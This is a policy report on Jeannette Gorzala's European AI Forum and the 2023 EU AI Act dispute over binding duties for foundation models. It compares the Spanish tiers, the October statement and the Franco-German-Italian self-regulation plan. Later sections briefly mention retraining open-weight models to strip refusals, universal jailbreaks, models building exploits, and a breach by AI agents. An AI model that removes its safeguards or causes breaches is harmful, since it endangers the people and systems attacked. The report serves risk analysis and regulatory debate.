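# Jeannette Gorzala on regulating foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

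## What was in dispute in 2023, and what part did Gorzala play?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement on it in December 2023 and adopted it the following year. One of their last disputes concerned foundation models, which are AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The institutions disagreed over whether the law should place binding duties on the companies that build these models, or only on the companies that turn them into products for a particular use.

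Jeannette Gorzala, an Austrian lawyer, took part in the debate as vice president of the European AI Forum (EAIF), an association of AI companies. Legislators settled on binding duties for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Those duties already apply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026), while a May 2026 political deal delays the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

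### Regulating the use or the model

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by what people do with it. It banned a few uses, put strict rules on "high-risk" uses and required transparency for certain low-risk ones. The Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of the total (Kutterer 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). In *Der AI Act*, Rainer Palmstorfer, a professor of European law in Linz, classes the Act as product-safety law. Most of the duties therefore fell on the provider, the company that develops the finished AI system and places it on the market, much as safety law treats a manufacturer.

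Suppose a small software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants using a language model, a trained network that the firm rents from a large AI company. The program has one stated purpose, but other customers may use the same model to translate contracts or write code. Bird & Bird's *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023) confirms that employment is among the Act's high-risk areas, so under the 2021 draft the recruitment firm would have carried the high-risk duties. The model company would have had very few duties. According to Kutterer, the draft included suppliers of pre-trained models in a general appeal to third parties to "cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that used their components.

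This division of labour made sense for the AI that the Commission had in mind, mostly narrow models trained for one job, such as classifying images. A firm that trains its own ranking model on its own data knows what went into it. The Commission expected a firm that bought a component to get the necessary information from the supplier. Connor Dunlop, a policy researcher, said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations* that the Commission had known about general-purpose models all along and had expected the Act to cover them once somebody put one to a high-risk use.

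Foundation models fit this scheme badly. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that with older machine learning, developers needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. A foundation model is a common base for many applications, and because it has no specific purpose, it has no obvious risk category. The recruitment firm in the example is accountable for a model whose training data it has never seen, and it is a small customer of a company that has many others.

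OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. According to Kutterer, the Slovenian presidency had excluded general-purpose AI, and the French presidency then included it where it might serve a high-risk use. The Czech presidency kept the French approach but left the details to a later implementing act, which avoided a clash between governments. The Council's text left a large gap, because a model company could escape regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service. In the example, one line forbidding use in hiring would have exempted the model company, and the recruitment firm would have had to find another supplier.

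Parliament moved more slowly and so had time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a position with 771 amendments to the Commission's draft, among them a new Article 28b on foundation models. The article covered every foundation model regardless of risk category, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) points out. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, went through the duties in the version that two parliamentary committees had agreed in May. Providers of foundation models would have had to:

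- demonstrate, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, both before and during development;
- examine whether their data sources were suitable and where they might be biased;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and meet sustainability standards;
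- write extensive technical documentation, with instructions that companies building on the model could follow;
- register the model in an EU database before making it available.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Under Article 28b, the recruitment firm would still have been the provider of a high-risk tool, with all of a provider's duties. But the model company would have had duties of its own, even if nobody ever used its model for hiring. The recruitment firm would also have been entitled to documentation, whereas under the 2021 draft it had to ask for cooperation.

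Supporters of this approach argued that if the law did not regulate the models, startups building on one such as OpenAI's GPT-4 might be "stuck with the legal ramifications", as Sifted's *‘Everybody is just kind of holding their breath’* summarised the argument shortly before the December negotiations. Parliament also wanted to deal with some problems early. Gstrein and colleagues give the example of language biases, which a developer can address during training whatever the model's final application. Opponents held that the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so how much regulation it needs depends on its use. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the technology industry, had backed rules "based on the uses of AI, not the technology itself". In *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), it complained that the late push to regulate foundation models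 had reversed that principle.

Much of this disagreement is about who can find and fix a given fault. If the language model is biased against certain names, the model company is best placed to correct it. If an employer rejects everyone below an arbitrary score without reading their applications, the model company may never learn of it. The recruitment tool can go wrong in both ways, which is a fair argument for putting some duties on each company. That argument does not settle how large the model company's share should be, or whether it should be the same for every model company.

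### The trilogue and the Spanish proposal

The institutions settle such differences in a trilogue. Once Parliament and the Council have each adopted a position, small teams from both negotiate a common text in private, with the Commission taking part. The member state that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency, which was Spain in the second half of 2023, speaks for all the governments. Parliament sent its rapporteurs, the members responsible for the AI Act, who included Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei.

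A deal in the trilogue is provisional until the Council and Parliament both approve it. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes that four member states may be enough to block a decision in the Council. Spain therefore could not simply drop the objections of large countries to get a deal. This mattered in November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed the Spanish approach and called for what the German AI Association (2023) described as "mandatory self-regulation".

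Substantive talks began in July. On 12 October, officials at the Austrian Ministry of Finance told a meeting in Vienna that the negotiators had agreed on the less controversial chapters (*KI und Regulierung*, 2023). They said the open points included the national-security exemption, the definition of an AI system, the prohibited practices and how far the Act should cover foundation models. Time was short because a new Parliament would be elected in June 2024. On the eve of the 24 October trilogue, Tudorache told euronews that he saw no scenario in which the foundation-model provisions would disappear. Fleming-Jones reported in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that the negotiators still lacked technical criteria for deciding which models those provisions should cover.

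Spain's answer, circulated ahead of that meeting, was to grade the duties. The EAIF summarised the plan in the paper it published on the day, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), and this summary gives three tiers:

- **All foundation models.** Providers would document the model and its training, evaluate it against benchmarks and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm.
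- **"Very capable" foundation models.** Providers would face additional requirements, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The dividing line would be training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).
- **Widely used general-purpose systems.** This tier concerned products built on the models, and a system would enter it once its registered business or retail users passed a certain number.

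Spain's proposal differed from Article 28b mainly in reserving the heavier duties for the largest foundation models, whereas Parliament had wanted the same duties for all of them. In the recruitment example, the model company would always have had to provide documentation and test its model, but it would have needed outside red-teaming only if the model had passed the compute threshold. The tier for widely used systems would not have covered the recruitment tool, because the tool has a single purpose. That tier could have covered a general chat assistant with a large number of business customers, even if its underlying model was small.

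Industry disliked parts of the plan for different reasons. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google warned of overlapping layers of obligations and recommended dropping the tier for widely used systems. The EAIF accepted the idea of tiers but rejected compute as the measure, and proposed binding duties that depended on how open a provider was about its model.

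### Gorzala and the European AI Forum

Gorzala is a founding partner of the law firm go_legal and works on business law and AI. According to a speaker biography from the conference organiser UNLEASH, she has more than 15 years of experience in corporate, mergers-and-acquisitions and digital law and is chief policy officer of AI Austria, a think tank that belongs to the European AI Forum (EAIF). In April 2024 the programme of a forum on AI in business, printed in the Austrian Parliament's *KI-Anwendungen in Österreichs Wirtschaft* (2024), described her as the founder of Act.AI.Now, an initiative for AI literacy. The government site Digital Austria lists her among the eleven members of Austria's AI Advisory Board. The executive board announced in the *EAIF newsletter* (2025) no longer includes her.

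AI Austria published its own paper on the Commission's draft. The paper, which has no date or named author, asked for a firmer ban on biometric mass surveillance, better support in regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new products) and more detailed compliance standards. It did not mention foundation models. It also argued that a company should not be able to avoid the rules by reaching the same result with a technology outside the legal definition of AI, so AI Austria was not opposed to regulation as such.

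The EAIF grew out of a conference in June 2020, at the end of Croatia's Council presidency. The Croatian, French and German AI associations founded it to give startups a voice in making European AI rules. By December 2023 it had nine national member associations, from Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. It said it had more than 2,000 "AI entrepreneurs". Other descriptions refer to 2,000 companies, but the Netherlands AI Coalition, one of the nine, counts small firms, large companies, organisations and individual experts among the 2,000. The European AI Forum (2025) later reported over 3,000 members.

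It is unusual for an industry body to ask for binding duties on part of its own industry, but the EAIF's members had conflicting interests. Those that built products on other companies' models stood to gain, because duties on the model companies would bring them information and remove some of their legal risk. Members that trained their own models would have had to bear costs, and one of them, the German developer Aleph Alpha, co-signed the EAIF's October paper. The paper also included complaints about bureaucracy and slower market entry. The EAIF's support for binding rules is therefore good evidence that part of Europe's AI industry thought it could operate under them, and perhaps profit from them, but weaker evidence that the rules were the right ones for the public.

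How much Gorzala personally shaped the law is difficult to establish. The introduction to an interview with her credits her with a significant role in the Act's development. The EAIF's account of its own lobbying is more concrete: a round table with the Commission official Kilian Gross one week after the draft came out, feedback in the public consultation, support for a survey of the Act's likely impact in 2022, and regular exchanges with all three institutions. It does not divide this work among its officers. Her views on foundation models have to come from a small number of texts, and several of them are mostly or wholly in other people's words:

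- **The October statement, 24 October 2023.** This is the paper on the Spanish proposal, issued by the EAIF with Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. It has no named author and quotes nobody, so it documents the position of four organisations. Gorzala was vice president of one of them.
- **The EAIF's press statement, 10 December 2023.** The European AI Forum's *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023) has one quotation from Gorzala, about the Act as a whole. The comment on general-purpose models comes from Daniel Abbou, the president, and another on research and startups from Marloes Pomp, also a vice president. The rest is unsigned.
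- **A remark to Sifted, December 2023.** Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, repeated part of a sentence in Fortune. It concerns the provisions for smaller companies.
- **A podcast, December 2023.** Gorzala discussed the deal with the Austrian outlet Trending Topics. The published description of Trending Topics' *AI Act* is the outlet's own text and lists subjects, not her opinions.
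- **An interview with Schrack Seconet, undated.** The Viennese security-technology company spoke to Gorzala soon after the agreement. Schrack Seconet's *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence* prints her answers at length, including one on the rules for large language models, and is the fullest statement in her own words.

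## Which binding duties did Gorzala's organisation propose?

In the October statement, the EAIF and its three co-signatories answered the Spanish plan with a counter-proposal that would have required all providers of foundation models to document and test their models. Providers that kept their models secret would also have had to let outsiders check those models.

### The complaint about the Spanish duties

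The signatories objected that Spain had left the duties undefined. For example, the lowest tier of Spain's plan would have required every provider to evaluate its model against benchmarks, but the European AI Forum could not tell from the plan how a company would do this. It found the outside red-teaming for "very capable" models just as unclear. It compared the vetted testers to "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority from online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and asked for defined requirements and transparent standards. Spain also had not settled how companies would protect intellectual property and business secrets.

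The signatories also warned that the extra requirements would raise operating costs and delay market entry. They wrote about AI companies in general and gave no figures. The argument is stronger for small companies, because testing and documenting a model costs much the same whatever the company's revenue. The Brussels think tank Bruegel had made this version of the argument three months earlier in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023), which warned that imposing every duty in full on every provider would entrench leaders such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bruegel wanted lighter testing for models that were not systemically important, whereas the EAIF and its co-signatories proposed relief for providers that published their models.

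### Duties for all models, and more for closed ones

Four duties would have applied to every foundation model:

- **Documentation of the model and its risks.** This included how and why the provider had collected its data, the training and fine-tuning data, the people who had helped adapt the model by rating its answers, known risks, evaluation results and environmental impact.
- **Documentation for replication.** The provider would write a technical paper on the training process and code, down to configuration settings and the measurements it had logged during training.
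- **Internal red-teaming.** The AI Office, a new EU supervisory body then under negotiation, would work out the method with interested parties. The EAIF offered to help.
- **Cooperation with the authority.** After an alert, the provider would disclose information for an inspection, with safeguards for intellectual property and business secrets.

This list is longer than the list of duties in Spain's lowest tier. It partly addresses the vagueness the signatories complained about, but does little about the paperwork.

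A provider would have had no further duties if it published the model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. Such models count as open in the statement. The replication paper is not on the list of things to publish, so the provider of an open model would have had to describe its training process in writing but would not have had to publish the description.

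All other models counted as closed, whatever their size. Before release, their providers would have had to submit them to red-teaming by outsiders vetted by the AI Office and send the Office the results. They would also have had to set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. After release, independent auditors would have regularly checked compliance. Providers of closed models would also have had to tell downstream providers about the model, its risks and how to use it responsibly.

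The signatories criticised Spain for leaving external red-teaming undefined, but adopted it themselves without defining who could qualify as a tester or what a test had to cover. They also did not say whether the AI Office could stop a release after a bad result. The Mozilla Foundation raised a similar concern about Parliament's text, fearing a "performative check-box exercise" because the text called for independent experts but set no criteria for their independence.

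### Two equally capable models

Suppose companies A and B have trained equally capable language models. A publishes its model with the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use. B sells access to its model over the internet and publishes nothing. The recruitment-software firm from the earlier example could build its product on either model.

| Duty | Company A (open) | Company B (closed) |
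|---|---|---|
| Document the model, its risks and its training | Yes, and publish the part on risks | Yes, but no need to publish it |
| Internal red-teaming | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose information to the authority after an alert | Yes | Yes |
| External red-teaming before release | No | Yes, with results to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment and mitigation system | No | Yes |
| Independent audits after release | No | Yes, regularly |
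| Inform the recruitment firm | Through the published documents | Directly |

The recruitment firm gets its information in both cases, which is the soundest part of the scheme. The German AI Association pointed out a month later that missing documentation could also concentrate the market, because customers may move to the few model companies rich enough to promise them compensation for legal claims.

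Spain's plan tied outside red-teaming to the compute threshold, but the EAIF's scheme required it for B models of any size. A startup with a small, secret model could therefore have faced heavier duties than under the Spanish tiers, which fits poorly with the signatories' complaint about burdens. They could reply that the startup is free to publish its model, but for a company that sells access to its model, publishing may mean giving away its main asset.

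### Why secrecy should bring outside checks

The signatories assumed that nobody yet knew how to evaluate foundation models and reduce their risks in a targeted way, mainly because information about code, data, training and evaluations was missing. Researchers and customers can look for faults themselves if a provider publishes that information; otherwise, someone with privileged access has to do it for them. The scheme also encourages companies to publish by exempting those that do from the audits.

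Stability AI, which develops open models and so had a commercial interest, made a similar argument. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, the company wrote that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" of an open model, whereas they may have to trust the developer of a closed one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) support the point about scrutiny in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They note that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, and that red-teamers can attack a downloaded model with the same tools a real attacker would use. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its GLM models.

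The EAIF's scheme made publication decisive on its own, while Bruegel had suggested giving openness a smaller role. In Bruegel's proposal, outside access to a model was one factor that might help decide which providers bore the full duties, along with data sources, computing resources and money invested. A company that kept its code secret could have earned similar credit by letting vetted experts review it.

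### A published model can still be dangerous

Now suppose that both models can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Vetted testers examine B's model before release. Nobody outside A has to examine A's, although anyone will be able to download it, train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and run it unobserved. If someone later finds a serious problem, B can repair or withdraw its model, but A cannot recall the downloaded copies.

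Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe this as the distinctive risk of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Hosting sites can delete the files, which hinders casual users, but determined ones will find or keep a copy. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should not release such models without a risk evaluation, which should include the tests used for closed models and further tests for what people could do by retraining the model. The October statement would have required less testing of open models than of closed ones.

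How much this matters depends on how capable the published models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) compared models on one index of benchmark scores and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model released 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have had stronger private models earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

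Kimi and Fable 5.1 are close to real-life examples of A and B. Under the October statement, Anthropic would have had to submit Fable 5.1 to outside testing and audits. The company behind Kimi would not have had to do either for a model with the same score, provided it published the required documents.

Other measurements give similar lags, all under a year. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For cyberattack skills, it gives six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months in summer 2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. These tests differ too much to establish a trend.

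There have been short lags before. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. But a model a few months behind the best can now do more damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Such models still have limits. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, the earlier GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11.

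Safeguards on open-weight models were also weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. AISI and SaferAI provided the independent scrutiny the signatories had hoped for, but at least one of them, AISI, tested GLM-5.2 after its weights were public, when its developer could no longer withdraw it.

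Defenders of the exemption reply that A would still have had to red-team its own model and answer the authority after an alert. They also argue that closed models are not secure either. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, in closed models from xAI and Google. Finally, they argue that open models help people defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents.

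The most persuasive reply concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If criminals can get the same help from a jailbroken closed model, publishing A's model may add little risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the comparison between open-weight and closed models as unsettled. But a provider would have to show by testing that the marginal risk is low, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over many releases. The exemption is easiest to defend for models too weak to do serious harm, for which Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks.

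Tse and colleagues propose nearly the opposite rule to the EAIF's, even though one of the two organisations behind their framework publishes its own models. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and judge it by what a skilled attacker could get out of it after retraining. Z.AI took a step in this direction with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model before the public could download it, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The Firefox result suggests that these steps did not make the model harmless.

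The division between open and closed models therefore suits some duties better than others. Publication can replace a duty to inform downstream providers, and perhaps some routine audits, but not a test before release. A better version of the scheme would require outside testing of both A's and B's models if they could do serious harm. Legislators would then need a way to identify such models, and the signatories had rejected the one on offer, training compute.

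### What an open provider could withhold

The statement made publication "subject to issues of intellectual property rights and maintaining business secrets". AI companies guard their training data and methods among their closest secrets, so this exception could cover much of what the public would need to see. The signatories knew the problem, as they complained in the same paper about "open-washing", the practice of claiming openness while keeping important things back. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the AI Act's rules, companies may do this by withholding documentation or parts of the technology, or by restricting access through sign-up forms and licences.

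There is good evidence that companies publish weights without much documentation. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their models, from training data to effects on society. Companies with open flagship models did better on average, but they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. That is lower than the score of about 40 that the published averages imply for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagship models were closed. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

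The scheme's reach depends on how strictly the exception is read. Under a strict reading, a provider that publishes its weights but little about its data or risks counts as closed and must undergo outside red-teaming and audits. This would probably apply to many of today's open-weight models, which would remove much of the safety objection. Under a generous reading, the same provider can invoke business secrets, count as open and avoid both requirements.

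There were good reasons for some kind of exception. The German AI Association feared that forced disclosure of trade secrets would disadvantage European developers against foreign ones, and without any protection few companies would have chosen to publish. The authority would still have had some access to the secrets, because every provider had to write the documentation and the authority could ask for information after an alert. But an alert may come too late if the weights are already public.

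The signatories did not say who would decide what counted as a secret. If the provider decided, it could largely choose its own category. The AI Office could have decided instead, or vetted experts could have read the withheld documents in confidence, much as Bruegel had suggested for unpublished code. The provider would then have kept its secrets from competitors but had to show someone independent that it qualified for the exemption.

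## How did this differ from the self-regulation France, Germany and Italy wanted?

Seventeen days after the October statement, talks on foundation models broke down because France, Germany and Italy no longer wanted the AI Act to impose duties on the companies that build them. They proposed that these companies follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. The EAIF and its co-signatories also relied heavily on documentation, but they wanted the law to require it and outsiders to test closed models.

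### The breakdown in November

A deal had seemed close. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), Parliament had given up its demand for the same duties on all foundation models, and on 5 November Spain presented a draft with stricter duties for the most powerful ones. All providers would have documented what their models could and could not do and shown that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have registered them in a public EU database, assessed their systemic risks and undergone audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to define it within 18 months of the Act coming into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

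On 9 November, national officials met in the Council's telecommunications working party, a technical committee. Some of them now opposed any rules for foundation models, led by France with support from Germany and Italy. The next day, Parliament's team met Spain, which held the Council presidency, and walked out because Spain had no clear mandate from the other governments, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, said the Act's chances had looked like "maybe 0% or 10%" at that moment. Five days later he put them at about even, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

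The three governments circulated a joint paper on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv (2023) reported on it the next day and later quoted an unnamed Parliament official who called it "a declaration of war". By 21 November, Table.Media expected no qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules on the models. Voss also rejected the paper. In a post quoted in Meyer's (2023) *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, he argued that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was asking for in the Act anyway.

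The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but softened the duties. Eight days later the two sides had still not agreed, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament would accept a code of conduct if it came with some binding duties, such as giving other companies the technical information they needed to comply with the Act. It also wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency, which had itself drafted binding duties three weeks earlier, replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

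### How "mandatory self-regulation" would have worked

The governments opposed "untested norms" for foundation models and presented self-regulation through codes of conduct as a temporary arrangement, for use "in the meantime". According to the joint paper, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the codes could follow principles from the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries were working out common rules for AI developers.

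The mandatory part was the model card, a document describing a model, its abilities and its limits. Developers would have had to make one available for every foundation model. The governments left the exact contents to best practice among developers, but gave examples: the number of parameters (weights), the intended use, known limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security.

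An "AI governance body" could have helped write guidelines and checked how developers used the cards. Companies could easily have reported a developer that broke the code, and the authority would have published suspected violations. There would have been no sanctions at first. After an observation period of unstated length, the EU could have introduced them if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem, but an analysis and an impact assessment would have had to come first.

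Suppose the recruitment-software firm from the earlier examples finds nothing in the model card about how the model treats foreign-sounding names, which it needs to know to meet its own duties. It can complain to the governance body, which will make the suspected breach public. If the model company still does nothing, nobody can fine it during the observation period, and the firm has to run its own tests or find another supplier.

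It is unclear how mandatory the cards were. The governments did not explain whether the Act itself would require them or what would happen to a company that refused to publish one. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and wrote that the plan amounted to lofty ethical principles with no external check. The second criticism is somewhat unfair. The governance body might have checked the cards, though the governments wrote only that it "could", and bad publicity can hurt a company that sells to other businesses.

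### The case for leaving models out of the law

The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications rather than in the technology. They still wanted some regulation of generative AI and were open to rules for general-purpose systems. Under their plan, Meyer explained, the Act would have covered OpenAI's ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in the French developer Mistral, told Sifted that regulating a foundation model was like regulating a coding language.

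Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, gave a fuller defence of self-regulation on the eve of the December talks. In Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), its president, Ralf Wintergerst, argued that providers cannot foresee all the uses of their models and so cannot effectively assess or reduce the risks. He added that models were developing so fast that fixed rules would soon be out of date. In his view, self-regulation would still involve rules, because companies, researchers and civil society would write standards together, and these could be very specific.

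The speed of change does not by itself justify leaving a basic duty out of the law, because legislators can include the duty and leave the technical details to standards. The argument about speed still has some force, since ChatGPT had made the Commission's 2021 draft outdated in less than two years and a code of conduct is easier to revise than a statute.

The governments also wanted European companies to be able to compete. Kohn and van Neerven describe the fear that strict rules would put Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha at a severe disadvantage against American and Chinese developers. American companies were already far ahead in computing resources, funding, data and talent, but Aleph Alpha had just received a funding commitment of $500 million. On this view, new duties would have slowed European companies just as they were gaining ground. *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*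 (2023), by DIGITALEUROPE and national trade associations, argued more broadly, pointing out that only 8 percent of European companies used AI and that barely 3 percent of the world's AI "unicorns", startups valued at over a billion dollars, came from the EU.

The governments also had close ties to these companies. Meyer notes that Aleph Alpha had money from the German corporations SAP and Bosch, and that Mistral's lobbying was led by its co-founder Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. These ties help to explain why the governments changed course, but they do not make the governments' argument wrong.

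### The case against

Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, thought self-regulation would fail because a company can leave a code when it loses interest. At a Science Media Center press briefing on 7 December, he gave the example of Elon Musk's Twitter, which had pulled out of one and left regulators with no way to act. Because the three governments called at least the model cards mandatory, the example applies better to the rest of the code, such as any promise to protect a model against misuse. According to a statement hosted by TU Wien CAIML, an AI centre at Vienna's technical university, self-regulation had failed when social media were new and would fail again with AI for the same reasons.

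Hacker also disputed the cost argument. He cited a new study in which The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, estimated that a top-class foundation model cost about €60 million to develop and that complying with Parliament's proposal would cost about 1 percent of that, or some €600,000. Hacker thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford this, especially as the proposed rules mostly required what good companies already did, such as red-teaming.

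This is good evidence against the claim that the rules would have crippled developers of large models. It is weaker evidence about smaller models, for which the same paperwork would take a bigger share of the budget, and it leaves out the cost of a delayed release or a disclosed trade secret. Hacker's point about existing practice also limits the benefit of a law. If careful companies already test their models, a law adds little to what they do, and its main benefit is that it binds companies that do not test, or that stop testing when money is short.

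The lack of duties on model providers would have affected smaller companies most directly. Bareis argued that the three governments would shift all the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of downstream users, public agencies and small firms. "All" is too strong, since a good model card would have helped these firms. But model companies would not have faced fines for withholding information these firms needed. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found it paradoxical that the companies able to build the riskiest AI would be the least regulated.

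Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford who spoke at the same briefing as Hacker, compared a flawed model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. Wachter said it would make little sense to force every household to install a filter and do nothing about the spring. Wachter wanted duties for both model providers and downstream users, and rejected the argument that providers cannot foresee how people will use their models. Wachter said a technology with so many uses that nobody can estimate its risks would be high-risk by definition.

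That probably goes too far, because a versatile model may be too weak to do much harm. A narrower and more convincing reply to Bitkom is that a model company can test whether its model produces biased answers or working malware, even though it cannot foresee every use.

Germany's data protection authorities disagreed with their own government and opposed replacing the Act's rules for foundation models with self-regulation, Table.Media reported on 30 November. Their joint conference, the DSK, warned that the resulting legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies. France, Germany and Italy had also appealed to legal certainty in their joint paper, but a firm that builds on someone else's model gets little certainty from a code whose enforcement is still undecided.

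### The joint paper and the October statement

The two plans had more in common than the argument over them suggests, as a comparison on four points shows.

| | October statement | Joint paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound?** | All providers, with extra duties for closed models | All providers, with no tiers |
| **To what?** | Detailed documentation and internal red-teaming; for closed models also outside red-teaming and a risk-management system | A model card for each model, and a code of conduct |
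| **Who checks?** | The AI Office, with vetted testers and independent auditors for closed models | A governance body that "could" check the cards; companies can report breaches |
| **What follows a breach?** | No penalties named; providers that publish too little face the duties for closed models | Publicity for suspected breaches; no sanctions at first |

Like the three governments, the European AI Forum and its co-signatories wanted the Act to concentrate on how people use AI. They objected that Spain's plan did not fit the Act's "risk-based and use case-specific concept", which is close to what the governments wrote. Both groups also worried about red tape. Neither wanted Spain's special tier for very capable models, but only the governments opposed tiers as such.

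The signatories only partly followed their own principle that regulation should depend on how a model is used. The duties they proposed applied to a foundation model before anyone had put it to a particular use, and the heavier duties depended on secrecy rather than use. The three governments followed the principle more consistently, but their approach gave downstream companies weaker rights to information.

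The October statement is weakest on penalties. Its signatories wanted the duties they proposed to be included in the Act, so they presumably expected the Act's ordinary fines to apply, but they did not say so. The clearer difference is that the October statement called for outsiders to check closed models, whereas the joint paper relied mainly on developers to describe their own models and on other companies to complain.

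### A divided industry

Aleph Alpha co-signed a proposal for binding duties on 24 October, but within weeks commentators were naming it among the companies whose pressure had led the German government to oppose such duties. The signatories had called their scheme "a possible middle ground", so Aleph Alpha may have accepted it as the best available answer to Spain's plan and then preferred the lighter option once governments offered one. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it wanted to be regulated.

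Bitkom backed the three governments with few reservations. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), published five days after the joint paper, Wintergerst called the graded approach a mistake because a model's size does not measure its risk, and warned that it could drive companies and experts abroad. Other business groups wanted something in between. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, opposed both overregulating model developers and releasing them from all responsibility. It insisted that a G7 code should not replace important transparency requirements.

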